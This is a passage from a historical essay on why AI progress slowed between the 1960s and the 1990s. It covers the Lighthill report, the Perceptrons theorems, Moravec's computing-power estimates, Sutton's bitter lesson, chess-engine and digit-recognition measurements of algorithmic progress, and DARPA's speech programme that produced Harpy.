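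By the figures Dreyfus cited, five agencies had spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years. After ALPAC, the government cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Muehlhauser quotes. Some researchers had already given up. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that the Harvard Computation Laboratory had dropped its work on Russian to concentrate on English grammar, because the outlook for high-quality, fully automatic translation was so poor. In this branch of AI, the disappointment clearly preceded the cut.

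The money did buy some ideas. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that machine translation had failed as a technology but had some intellectual value. Its researchers had learned to write exact procedures instead of vague descriptions, to combine grammar and meaning, and to shorten searches through large stores of word meanings. AI researchers later presented some of these ideas as their own discoveries.

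### What Minsky and Papert proved in *Perceptrons*

*Perceptrons* (1969) is a mathematics book about the simple networks that Rosenblatt had made famous. The best-known example of their limits involves a unit with two inputs, each on or off, that should answer yes when exactly one input is on. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and answers yes if the total is above a threshold *t*.

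- With neither input on, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be below 0.
- With one input on, the answer must be yes, so each weight must be greater than *t*.
- With both inputs on, the total is therefore more than 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*. The unit answers yes when it should answer no.

No choice of weights avoids this. Minsky and Papert proved more generally that a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd only if at least one unit in its middle layer is connected to every point. On a machine with 400 photocells, that unit would need connections to all 400. They also proved that if each unit is connected to only a limited number of points, no perceptron can tell, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece.

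These theorems apply to networks with a single layer of trained weights. Adding a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2, solves the two-input problem. If each input has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 0.5, one input alone gives a total of 1, so the answer is yes. Both inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the answer is no. But nobody could yet train that extra layer in a large network. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more layers would be no more fruitful, but they presented this as a judgement and called confirming or rejecting it an important problem.

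Russell and Norvig blame Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* for the collapse in funding for neural networks. A rivalry between two schools of AI also lay behind it. As the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described them, one school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other took learning as its model and used statistics. Minsky and Papert were by then prominent in the first school, which kept most of the money. This is the best candidate for a cut that delayed progress, because neural networks later became central to AI. But they needed much faster computers and a way to train several layers, so steady funding in the 1970s might not have brought success much earlier.

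### The Lighthill report

In Britain the Science Research Council, which paid for most university science, was getting more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, and he had no background in AI. He spent 39 working days on the survey and charged £491.40. The council published it in 1973 with a long commentary by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and shorter comments by three others. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces all of them.

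Lighthill sorted the work into three categories:

- A, for advanced automation, was work on machines that would do particular jobs, such as reading print, recognising speech, translating or assembling products.
- C, for computer-based studies of the central nervous system, was work that used programs to test theories in psychology and neurobiology.
- B, for building robots, was supposed to be the bridge between them. It included any program that imitated a human ability without doing a useful job or explaining the brain, so it took in robots that stacked blocks and much of the work on language and problem solving.

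He thought categories A and C had achieved respectable results, though much less than people had hoped. Category B had failed, in his view, and without it there was no reason to treat AI as a single field. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years, as automation moved closer to engineering and brain modelling closer to biology.

His evidence for category A was that ordinary engineering kept doing better than AI. The British air safety authorities had accepted that an automatic landing system built with standard control theory would fail less than once in ten million landings. Speech programs could handle only a tiny vocabulary, and handwriting recognition appeared "completely out of reach". The AI programs that did work, such as Dendral, which inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, contained a large amount of detailed human knowledge about one subject.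 Programs that tried to solve problems in general had always disappointed, and he wrote that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

The hardest case for Lighthill's argument was Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss a table-top world of coloured blocks in ordinary English and carry out instructions such as stacking one block on another. Lighthill praised it at length and admitted it had revived many researchers' belief in AI. But a large computer with very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a few blocks. He thought conversation about any much wider subject would be impossible because of combinatorial explosion, which he singled out as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

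### How the possibilities multiply

A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, and each allows about 35 replies, so there are about 35 × 35 = 1,225 ways to play the next two turns. In general, there are about 35 to the power *n* lines of play that are *n* turns long. The table shows how long a computer would take to examine them all at a million a second, far faster than any computer of 1973 could manage.

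| Turns ahead | Lines of play | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | about 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Searching two more turns ahead multiplies the work by 1,225, so a computer a thousand times faster could search less than two turns further in the same time. This is what Lighthill meant when he wrote that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers.

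Better methods can slow the growth in the number of positions a program must examine. With alpha-beta pruning and a perfect order of moves, a program can look eight turns ahead by examining about three million positions instead of 2.3 trillion. A computer a thousand times faster can then look nearly four turns further ahead. Programs can also use rules of thumb to ignore most moves, but Dreyfus had pointed out in 1965 that every such rule either threw away some good moves or left the growth in place.

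Lighthill was most worried about programs that needed a lot of knowledge. If a program reasons by combining three facts at a time, 100 facts give it 161,700 possible combinations, and 1,000 facts give it about 166 million. Ten times as much knowledge means about a thousand times as much work, unless the program can tell which facts matter. Trying every combination can therefore work for a program that knows a little about blocks, but not for one that knows as much as a person.

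### The replies to Lighthill

Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, complained that Lighthill hadn't consulted the leading Americans, although the United States put at least twenty times as much effort into AI as Britain. He also objected to the label for category B. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of flight, he argued, but the link between aircraft design and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels. Michie thought that robots were likewise test equipment, and that the missing science was a theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive.

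Sutherland argued that B should stand for basic research, which had its own aims and had produced most of the ideas and programming languages used by people in the other two categories. He also thought that failed forecasts were irrelevant to the value of what researchers had done. But he was gloomier than Michie about Britain. He thought much of the work there was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that there were too few first-class people to make it worth spending a large sum, such as £1 million, at once. He wanted to send young researchers to America, buy a computer that could run American programs, and give anyone who proved able generous support for five to seven years. Michie rejected this view and cited a favourable assessment of Edinburgh by the American researcher Nils Nilsson.

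Needham largely agreed with Lighthill, though he warned that it would be disastrous for the council either to refuse all support for AI or to give it privileged access to money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh himself, shared Lighthill's view that the main scientific use of AI was to help explain the human mind, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for such work.

In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. Gregory's interest in the field came from his theory that the eyes supply too little information on their own, so the brain has to guess what it is seeing from what it already knows. On that theory, building a robot that recognises objects is an experiment in psychology, even if the robot does no useful work and has nothing like a nervous system.

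McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974), wrote that Lighthill's categories left out the main business of AI, which was to study the structure of problems and information independently of any application or the brain. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. He added that researchers had known about combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it.

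Lighthill and McCarthy disagreed most deeply about programs' need for so much human knowledge. Lighthill saw this as a serious setback, because the intelligence came from the programmer. McCarthy thought that working out how to represent knowledge in a program was the research problem, and that researchers would have to make progress on it before programs could acquire much knowledge for themselves. Lighthill was right about the next 25 years, since nobody built a general-purpose program in the twentieth century. But he was too pessimistic about learning. By the late 1990s, programs that had learned from examples were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques.

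McCarthy conceded that many papers reported that a computer had done something for the first time without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He also conceded that researchers occasionally announced general schemes for intelligence, all of which had fallen short of their predictions. Overall, he estimated that AI was making solid progress, faster than most social sciences and more slowly than many physical sciences. He had also bet £250 that a chess program would beat the Scottish master David Levy by 1978. The programs improved, but not enough to beat Levy, and McCarthy lost the bet.

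Researchers' opinions varied more than Lighthill suggested. He wrote that people who studied the work had generally concluded that highly general systems were unrealistic in the twentieth century. But in the 1972 survey, a sizeable minority of the computer scientists expected human-level machines by 1992, and most expected them by 2022.

### Why the council asked Lighthill

Drawing on Lighthill's papers, the historian Jon Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that the report was less independent than it appeared, because the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer about its direction. He also traces the criticism of category B to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. That belief made him likely to approve of A and C and to doubt the research in between. Agar finds the three categories ironic, because Michie himself,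 in a 1965 report for the council, had drawn the field as two large areas joined by a bridge, with a question mark on the bridge.

Money and personal quarrels also mattered. According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), the two main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers, and the cost seems to have worried the council. Edinburgh researchers were also competing for computer time and arguing over administrative duties, and the university had considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of Michie's department. So the council had reasons to want a sceptical report whether or not AI was running out of ideas. Its decision to commission a review is poor evidence that the field had stalled, although Lighthill's particular criticisms could still be right, and McCarthy and Longuet-Higgins accepted some of them.

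### What the funders did

In Britain, Bushell writes, funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. Russell and Norvig say the government ended support for AI in all but two universities. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, though research continued, and the next attempt at a major programme came only in 1982. That year Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge of his own report, claimed that it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university had reorganised the work and sidelined Michie.

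In the United States, most of the money for AI research came from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, argues that ARPA cut its AI funding in the 1970s because researchers hadn't delivered what they had promised. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who recalled that researchers felt they couldn't promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. According to Moravec, some people at the agency decided to teach them a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

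Political pressure would probably have reduced the budget anyway. The Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in 1969, pushed the agency away from basic research and toward projects with a clear military purpose. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, adds that the Vietnam War had made people question defence spending in general. An AI laboratory making excellent progress on a basic problem could have lost funding under the same rule.

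### Did the cuts cause the slowdown?

Disappointment usually seems to have come before the cuts. Newell and Simon gave up on GPS as a general system in 1967, while funding was still plentiful. In 1972, before his report had led to any grant cuts, Lighthill wrote that most researchers admitted to disappointment with the previous 25 years. The later cuts can't explain the earlier disappointment, but they could have prolonged the slowdown, especially in neural networks and in Britain.

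The British cuts were too small to slow the whole field. If Michie was right that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, closing every British project would have reduced the two countries' combined effort by less than 5%.

Even in the United States, it isn't clear that total funding fell for long. Muehlhauser notes that Nilsson's history of AI calls the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Nilsson says the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report hurt basic research, but the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. The usual story of an "AI winter", in which funding and confidence fell sharply after 1973, therefore fits some kinds of research much better than others. Nilsson also wrote that during the 1970s the field turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs for particular subjects, partly because general systems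 had proved so hard to build. In 1980, few people were still trying to build AGI, even though work on useful software was booming.

Skinner goes further, arguing that AI came under attack during an immensely fruitful period. She cites Feigenbaum's remark that the field still had plenty of low fruit to pick, and lists Dendral and new work on vision and the meaning of sentences as examples of its progress. Mahoney thought that researchers had picked the low-hanging fruit by the early 1960s, before these results. Skinner openly advocates computing, and Feigenbaum led much of the work he described, so both had reasons to be generous. Still, the new results were real, and they came from putting knowledge into programs, an approach that few people had tried by 1963.

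The best test of whether the cuts caused the slowdown would be a laboratory that kept its money. Danny Hillis visited the AI laboratory at MIT as a first-year student in 1974, found it growing explosively, and wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder. The laboratory had invented many new principles and powerful methods, but they didn't seem to work on larger problems. This is one man's memory, but it matches Lighthill's prediction that methods able to handle a table of blocks would not work on anything much larger, and a shortage of money doesn't explain it.

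## Computing power as another explanation for the slow years

Hillis saw promising methods fail on larger problems, which could mean that the methods were poor or that the computers were too small for them. Hans Moravec, who was working on computer vision at Stanford University in the mid-1970s, thought weak computers were one reason for the field's disappointing progress. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the machines in AI laboratories had about a millionth of the processing power of a human brain. He compared AI to early aviation, where designers with a weak engine had to get every other detail almost perfect, but "with enough power anything will fly". He expected the gap to close within ten years, which was far too optimistic.

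AI researchers weren't using the fastest machines either. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec wrote that the PDP-10 had been AI's standard computer for ten years. A new one had cost about half a million dollars, while the largest scientific computers cost around $10 million and ran about 100 times as fast. He thought researchers avoided the subject, partly because admitting their machines were hopelessly slow might make AI look impractical and cost them funding.

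In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the day would be enough for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He also thought that existing computers could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. By Moravec's figures, a laboratory computer would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to do everything that the human visual system does to a single image, and a newer model would need about nine hours. McCarthy pointed out that if speed was the only obstacle, Moravec could leave a program running overnight and show that it understood one picture. He noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

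This is a good argument against the view that the right program already existed in 1976, but it is weaker against the view that slow computers kept researchers from finding it. A researcher who waits 44 hours for each result can try only about 200 ideas a year. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec granted that the view that only concepts were missing could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

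### The big freeze

Moravec (1998), in *The big freeze*, argued that the million-fold gap hardly changed between 1960 and 1990. Computers became much cheaper, but AI researchers bought cheaper machines and many more of them, so the power available to each program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Moravec rated this below the power of an insect's brain.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, gives the prices behind this claim, and *AI's Sudden Boil* continues the series to 2000.

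| Period | Typical price of an AI computer | Power per program |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | about 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |
| 2000 | a few thousand dollars | 1,000 MIPS |

From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, the computing power that a dollar could buy rose about a thousandfold, but the price of a typical machine fell a thousandfold, so typical machines had about the same computing power throughout. Once the price could fall no further, each new machine was faster than the last.

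Moravec blamed the freeze partly on falling budgets. That fits the cuts at ARPA in the 1970s. But if Nilsson is right that overall funding boomed from about 1975 to 1985, the growing number of machines must have mattered more than the shortage of money. Either way, faster computers existed and AI researchers mostly did without them, so the freeze did not reflect a limit of the technology.

Chess was the main exception, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and people who designed special chess machines. In March 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as those earlier chess programs had used. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means scoring about three points out of four, the best programs rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec attributes the rise to a handful of good ideas and, above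 all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. So a branch of AI that had fast computers throughout the slow years kept improving. But looking further ahead almost always helps in chess, and faster computers may not have helped programs for understanding English as much.

Events after 1990 also fit Moravec's account. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, programs appeared that could read most printed text, using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones soon learned everything that way. A learning program has to weigh many hypotheses at once, so a carefully handcrafted program beats it on a slow machine but loses to it on a fast one. A fair test in 1975 would therefore have favored handcrafted programs.

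### How much computing a brain does

To measure how far AI programs were from human ability, Moravec (1998) needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he started from the retina, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job.

1. A million fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one reports on an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
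2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

The third step is the doubtful one, because the result depends on whether one compares volumes, as Moravec did, or numbers of nerve cells. He puts those numbers at about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. The brain therefore has only 1,000 times as many cells as the retina, and on that basis matching it would take 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

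He checked his figure for the brain against Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little.

AI programs had 1,000 MIPS each in 2000, so reaching the human figure of 100 million MIPS required a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. They would reach it in 2017 if computing power doubled every year, around 2025 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2034 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected machines this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The smaller estimate of 1 million MIPS needs only ten doublings, so at one doubling a year, ordinary AI computers would have been fast enough by 2010. No general intelligence appeared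 then, so on the smaller estimate something besides speed was still missing.

The freeze can explain at most part of the slow progress. If laboratories had kept buying $10 million computers, a program that had 1 MIPS in 1960 would have had about 100,000 MIPS by 1990, given Moravec's doubling times of two years until 1980 and 18 months in the 1980s. That is a thousandth of his figure for a brain. On his numbers, ending the freeze would probably have brought useful speech and vision programs years earlier, but not human-level computing before 1990.

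### The record of training compute

Programs that learn provide a second record. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many calculations it took to train 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Up to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly matching Moore's Law. At that rate it would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, a period when Moravec says the computing power available to AI programs did not increase.

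Part of the conflict disappears because MIPS measures speed, while training compute is speed multiplied by running time. A 1 MIPS computer carries out 60 million instructions in a minute and about 260 billion in three days, so a researcher willing to wait three days could use about 4,000 times as much computing on the same machine. Sevilla and colleagues also chose milestone systems, whose makers probably had better computers than most researchers. They had only 19 systems for the 58 years before 2010, so training compute could have stayed flat for a decade or more without this showing in their fitted line.

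Moravec was probably right about the ordinary laboratory, but the leading learning projects did use more computing over time. The two records are more consistent on how little computing anyone had. In 2010, at the end of the early trend, a whole training run used about 2 × 10^14 calculations. If one instruction counts as one calculation, the brain, which Moravec put at 100 million MIPS, would do that many in two seconds. By 2022 the largest runs used about 8 × 10^23 calculations, which would take the same brain roughly 250 years.

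After 2010 the doubling time of training compute fell to about six months. Hardware was not improving nearly that fast, so developers must have been spending more on each run. Anyone who extended the trend of 1952 to 2010 would have badly underestimated the compute used in later runs.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computing power, namely search and learning, have always proved the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He describes the same sequence in one field after another. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge hinders further work. Finally, someone overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computing power.

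Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by deep search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, speech programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did more calculation. Vision researchers first wrote detectors for edges and shapes, and later replaced them with networks that learned their own detectors.

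Dreyfus saw the same sequence in 1965 and also blamed the method, but he and Sutton would have funded different work. Dreyfus wanted a different kind of machine, while Sutton says a much faster ordinary computer is enough if the program searches or learns.

Sutton is a little unfair to the people he criticises. He says that most AI researchers worked as if the computing available to them were constant, when much more of it would inevitably arrive soon after a typical project ended. But on Moravec's figures, it was constant for most of them for thirty years. Putting knowledge in by hand was a sensible way to get results from a 1 MIPS computer when the next grant would buy another of the same speed.

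Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learning still depends on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network for each problem, and they choose and label the examples. The networks that label images work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need far more computing. Sutton partly concedes the point, since he lists that kind of structure among the few things that modern vision networks still build in.

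Brooks also objected to the money and energy the approach required. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, Moore's Law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He was right that a few companies would dominate, but wrong that the approach could not be sustained. Those companies kept paying for larger training runs, and the resulting models got much better.

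TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) objects that Sutton treats the aim of AI as recreating the problem-solver from nothing, when most people only want the problem solved. This objection matters much less to someone trying to build AGI than to a company selling a product. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's insight keeps proving right but asks where it stops applying, since some problems may not resemble search or learning closely enough. In all of Sutton's cases, a program can easily check whether it did well, because the game is won or the word is right, and he gives no example of a field where nobody can score the answers.

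The essay also leaves open how much ideas contributed. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and researchers had to work out how to search deeply or train many layers. When Sutton describes how computing power prevailed in speech recognition, he adds that "a means was found to put it to good use". Measuring how much such ideas contributed requires holding the hardware fixed while the ideas change.

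### New chess programs on old computers

Chess makes this easy because old programs still run and ratings put all of them on one scale. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post from August 2020, reports an experiment with Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016. The experimenter varied how many positions Stockfish could examine and simulated 10,000 matches against older programs and slowed-down copies of Stockfish. He then worked out which old computers could have examined that many positions in the time allowed.

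Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 with 68 MIPS, the speed of a desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue needed 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997. The post estimates that better methods reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, published by the same experimenter in July 2021, found that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 desktop, not a 1994 one. It used measured speeds of Stockfish on old processors instead of MIPS ratings. Desktop chess programs of the period did not reach that level until about 2006, so later ideas were worth about ten years of hardware progress. The speeds matched to each year could be off by perhaps a few-fold, and the old computers had less memory than the experiment allowed.

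He also measured how much Stockfish lost as he cut its computing.

| Positions examined per move | Stockfish 8 rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

Halving the computing power lowers Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at the top of the table, but by 335 at the bottom. Extra computing helps less and less once a program has plenty, and better ideas can't make up for a very slow machine. At 1 MIPS, the typical power during the freeze, Stockfish would probably have been rated below 1,900, so forty years of ideas would not have produced a champion on an ordinary AI researcher's machine. The best programs of 1980, on much larger computers, were already rated around 2,000.

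The experimenter also tried the reverse, an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, he matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. The old program needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the new one. Good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast between those years, and giving the old program eight times the computing gained it 189 rating points. That is half the gap between the two programs on one rating list and 30% of the gap in Stockfish's own tests. He concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of progress and better methods 50–70%.

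That seems to understate the contribution of better methods. Both gaps are between the two programs on equal hardware, so they already measure the effect of methods alone, and the 189 points from faster processors should be added to them. By this calculation, better methods account for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the total gain. The experimenter tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the split could differ at tournament speed.

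### Six fields before 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked for the same split across a wider range of problems. Grace gathered existing records and, where possible, subtracted the approximate contribution of faster hardware from the total improvement.

| Field | Rate of improvement | Contribution of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Logical satisfiability (finding values that make a formula true) | 5–15% a year | not separated |
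| Games | chess about 50 Elo points a year; Go about one stone a year | about half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | varied | about half |
| Optimisation with whole numbers | speed doubled every year | apparently all of it, since the tests used one computer |
| Machine learning | accuracy rose by less and less | not separated |

Overall, Grace found that gains from better methods were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, so methods contributed between a third and a half of the total. The improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

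Grace warned that the figures are probably too high. People report on fields that are improving quickly, and fields with a clear score improve faster than fields without one. The physics examples came from a report that argued for more spending on simulations.

Machine learning, the field closest to AGI, looked worst. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence improved from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but reached only about 93% by 2008. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, described a common pattern in language and vision, in which a trivial method does fairly well, a moderate effort brings a notable improvement, and even huge efforts after that bring little. In 1979 one graduate student wrote a program that extracted facts from news stories with about 40% accuracy. Davis thought the best systems 35 years later reached the mid-60s, though he stressed that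 the numbers were not strictly comparable.

This is better evidence for the low-hanging-fruit argument than Mahoney's list, because it follows the same tasks over time. But percentages can understate progress. Going from 90% to 93% accuracy removes almost a third of the remaining errors, and Grace points out that an extra point can add much more to software's usefulness when accuracy is high than when it is low. The plateau also didn't last. AI Impacts, a research project that hosts a summary of the findings, noted in 2017 that machine learning had since sped up. Davis had described the limits of the methods in use around 2012, and researchers were already replacing them.

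### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 adjustable weights and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network misread 102 of the test digits, or 5%. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt it as closely as he could. The original images were probably lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy trained on a laptop in roughly 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast, and misread 82 of 2,007 test digits.

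He then added later methods one at a time, without enlarging the network. The last two rows show the results when he gave it about seven times as many examples.

| Version | Digits misread | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 4.1% |
| Modern way of scoring mistakes during training | 87 | 4.4% |
| Plus a modern rule for adjusting the weights | 72 | 3.6% |
| Plus training images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.2% |
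| Plus switching off random units during training, and simpler units | 32 | 1.6% |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 examples | 54 | 2.7% |
| All the later methods with 50,000 examples | 24 | 1.25% |

Thirty-three years of ideas removed about 60% of the mistakes, but using them took nearly four times as much training, which would have lasted almost 12 days in 1989. More examples alone removed about a third of the mistakes. Faster computers alone removed none, because the same network makes the same mistakes whether it trains in three days or 90 seconds, and Karpathy found that extra passes through the data did not help the original version much.

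Faster computers would still have helped someone find those ideas. At three days a run, a workstation can finish about 120 experiments in a year. Karpathy's laptop could do the same number in three hours. Faster computers therefore made possible some of the progress that these comparisons credit to ideas. LeCun (2019) writes in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have greatly influenced neural-network research throughout its history.

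After making the changes in the table, Karpathy wrote that he had "started to taper out on the low hanging fruit of ideas". Further gains would have required a larger network, and in 1989 that would have meant a bigger computer. Many of the other inventions of those 33 years are of little use in such a small network, because they mainly keep the training of very large networks stable. AI researchers may likewise have used up the easy ideas at 1 MIPS and found new ones when faster computers arrived.

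None of this fits the view that researchers had found the important ideas by the early 1960s and little of value came afterwards. But these measurements cover only results, so each idea may still have taken more work than the one before. Grace also wanted to measure effort but mostly could not, because even when one person writes a chess program, outsiders rarely know how many hours it took or how much of the insight came from other people's programs.

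## Large targeted programmes and what they bought, 1971–1995

Grace could rarely find out how much effort an improvement had taken. Large programmes are easier to study because they had budgets, deadlines and written goals. Between 1971 and 1995, the governments of the United States, Japan and Britain paid for four programmes meant to achieve particular abilities sooner, and a group of American companies paid for Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense. If AI had mainly lacked money, these five programmes should have come close to their goals.

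### A numerical target for speech

The first programme went ahead over the objections of John Pierce, who had chaired the ALPAC review of machine translation and attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, quotes his complaint that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, making the work "an experience, not an experiment". Pierce thought that no machine could transcribe general speech unless it knew English about as well as a native speaker. Liberman believes the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC review. Most American researchers retreated to small problems, such as recognising single words, or left the field.

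Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971 anyway. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he wanted a system that could follow 10,000 words spoken by anyone. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to pay for five more. A study group under Allen Newell advised a smaller goal. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history, gives the terms the group settled on for 1976:

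- The system would accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room.
- It would know 1,000 words, use an artificial grammar and do one limited task, such as looking things up in a database.
- It would misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests. A wrong word didn't count if the system still did the right thing.
- It would take a few times as long as the speech itself, on a computer of 100 MIPS.

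### How Harpy worked

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of systems and expected to throw most of them away. Reddy gives their results in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| System | First shown | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | June 1972 | Separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning propose and test words | 31% of sentences right, averaged over several tasks |
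| Dragon | April 1974 | One network of all allowed sentences, searched in full | 49% right on a similar range of tasks, but 5 to 10 times slower |
| Hearsay-II | 1976 | Modules that share their guesses through a common "blackboard" | 84% of requests understood, with the 1,011-word vocabulary |
| Harpy | September 1976 | One network, searched only near the best path | 95% understood, with the same vocabulary and grammar |

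Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student, combined the best features of Hearsay-I and Dragon in Harpy. It worked in four steps:

1. Before anyone spoke, a program combined the grammar, the pronouncing dictionary and the rules for how words run together into one large network of sounds. Every path through the network was an acceptable way of saying an acceptable sentence.
2. Harpy cut the incoming speech into short segments and compared each one with stored examples of that speaker's sounds.
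3. It extended the paths that fitted so far, kept the best one and its near rivals, and dropped the rest.
4. At the end of the sentence, the best surviving path gave the words.

The third step is called beam search. Suppose the network has 10,000 points and only 200 lie on paths that still look plausible. For every piece of sound, Dragon would update all 10,000 points, while Harpy would update only the 200, a fiftieth of the work. The risk is that an unclear first word could make Harpy drop the right path permanently. Beam search worked despite this risk, and it remained the most widely used search method in speech recognition for decades.

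Harpy recognised 1,011 words and misunderstood 5% of requests, half the permitted error. Running on a 0.35 MIPS PDP-10, it took 80 times as long to process speech as the speech itself lasted, so a three-second sentence took four minutes. KubeDojo puts the cost at about $5 a sentence. But Harpy used only 28 million instructions for each second of speech (80 × 0.35 million), less than a tenth of what the study group had allowed. The gain was in method, because Carnegie Mellon used a much slower machine than the plan had assumed.

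### Did Harpy meet the goal?

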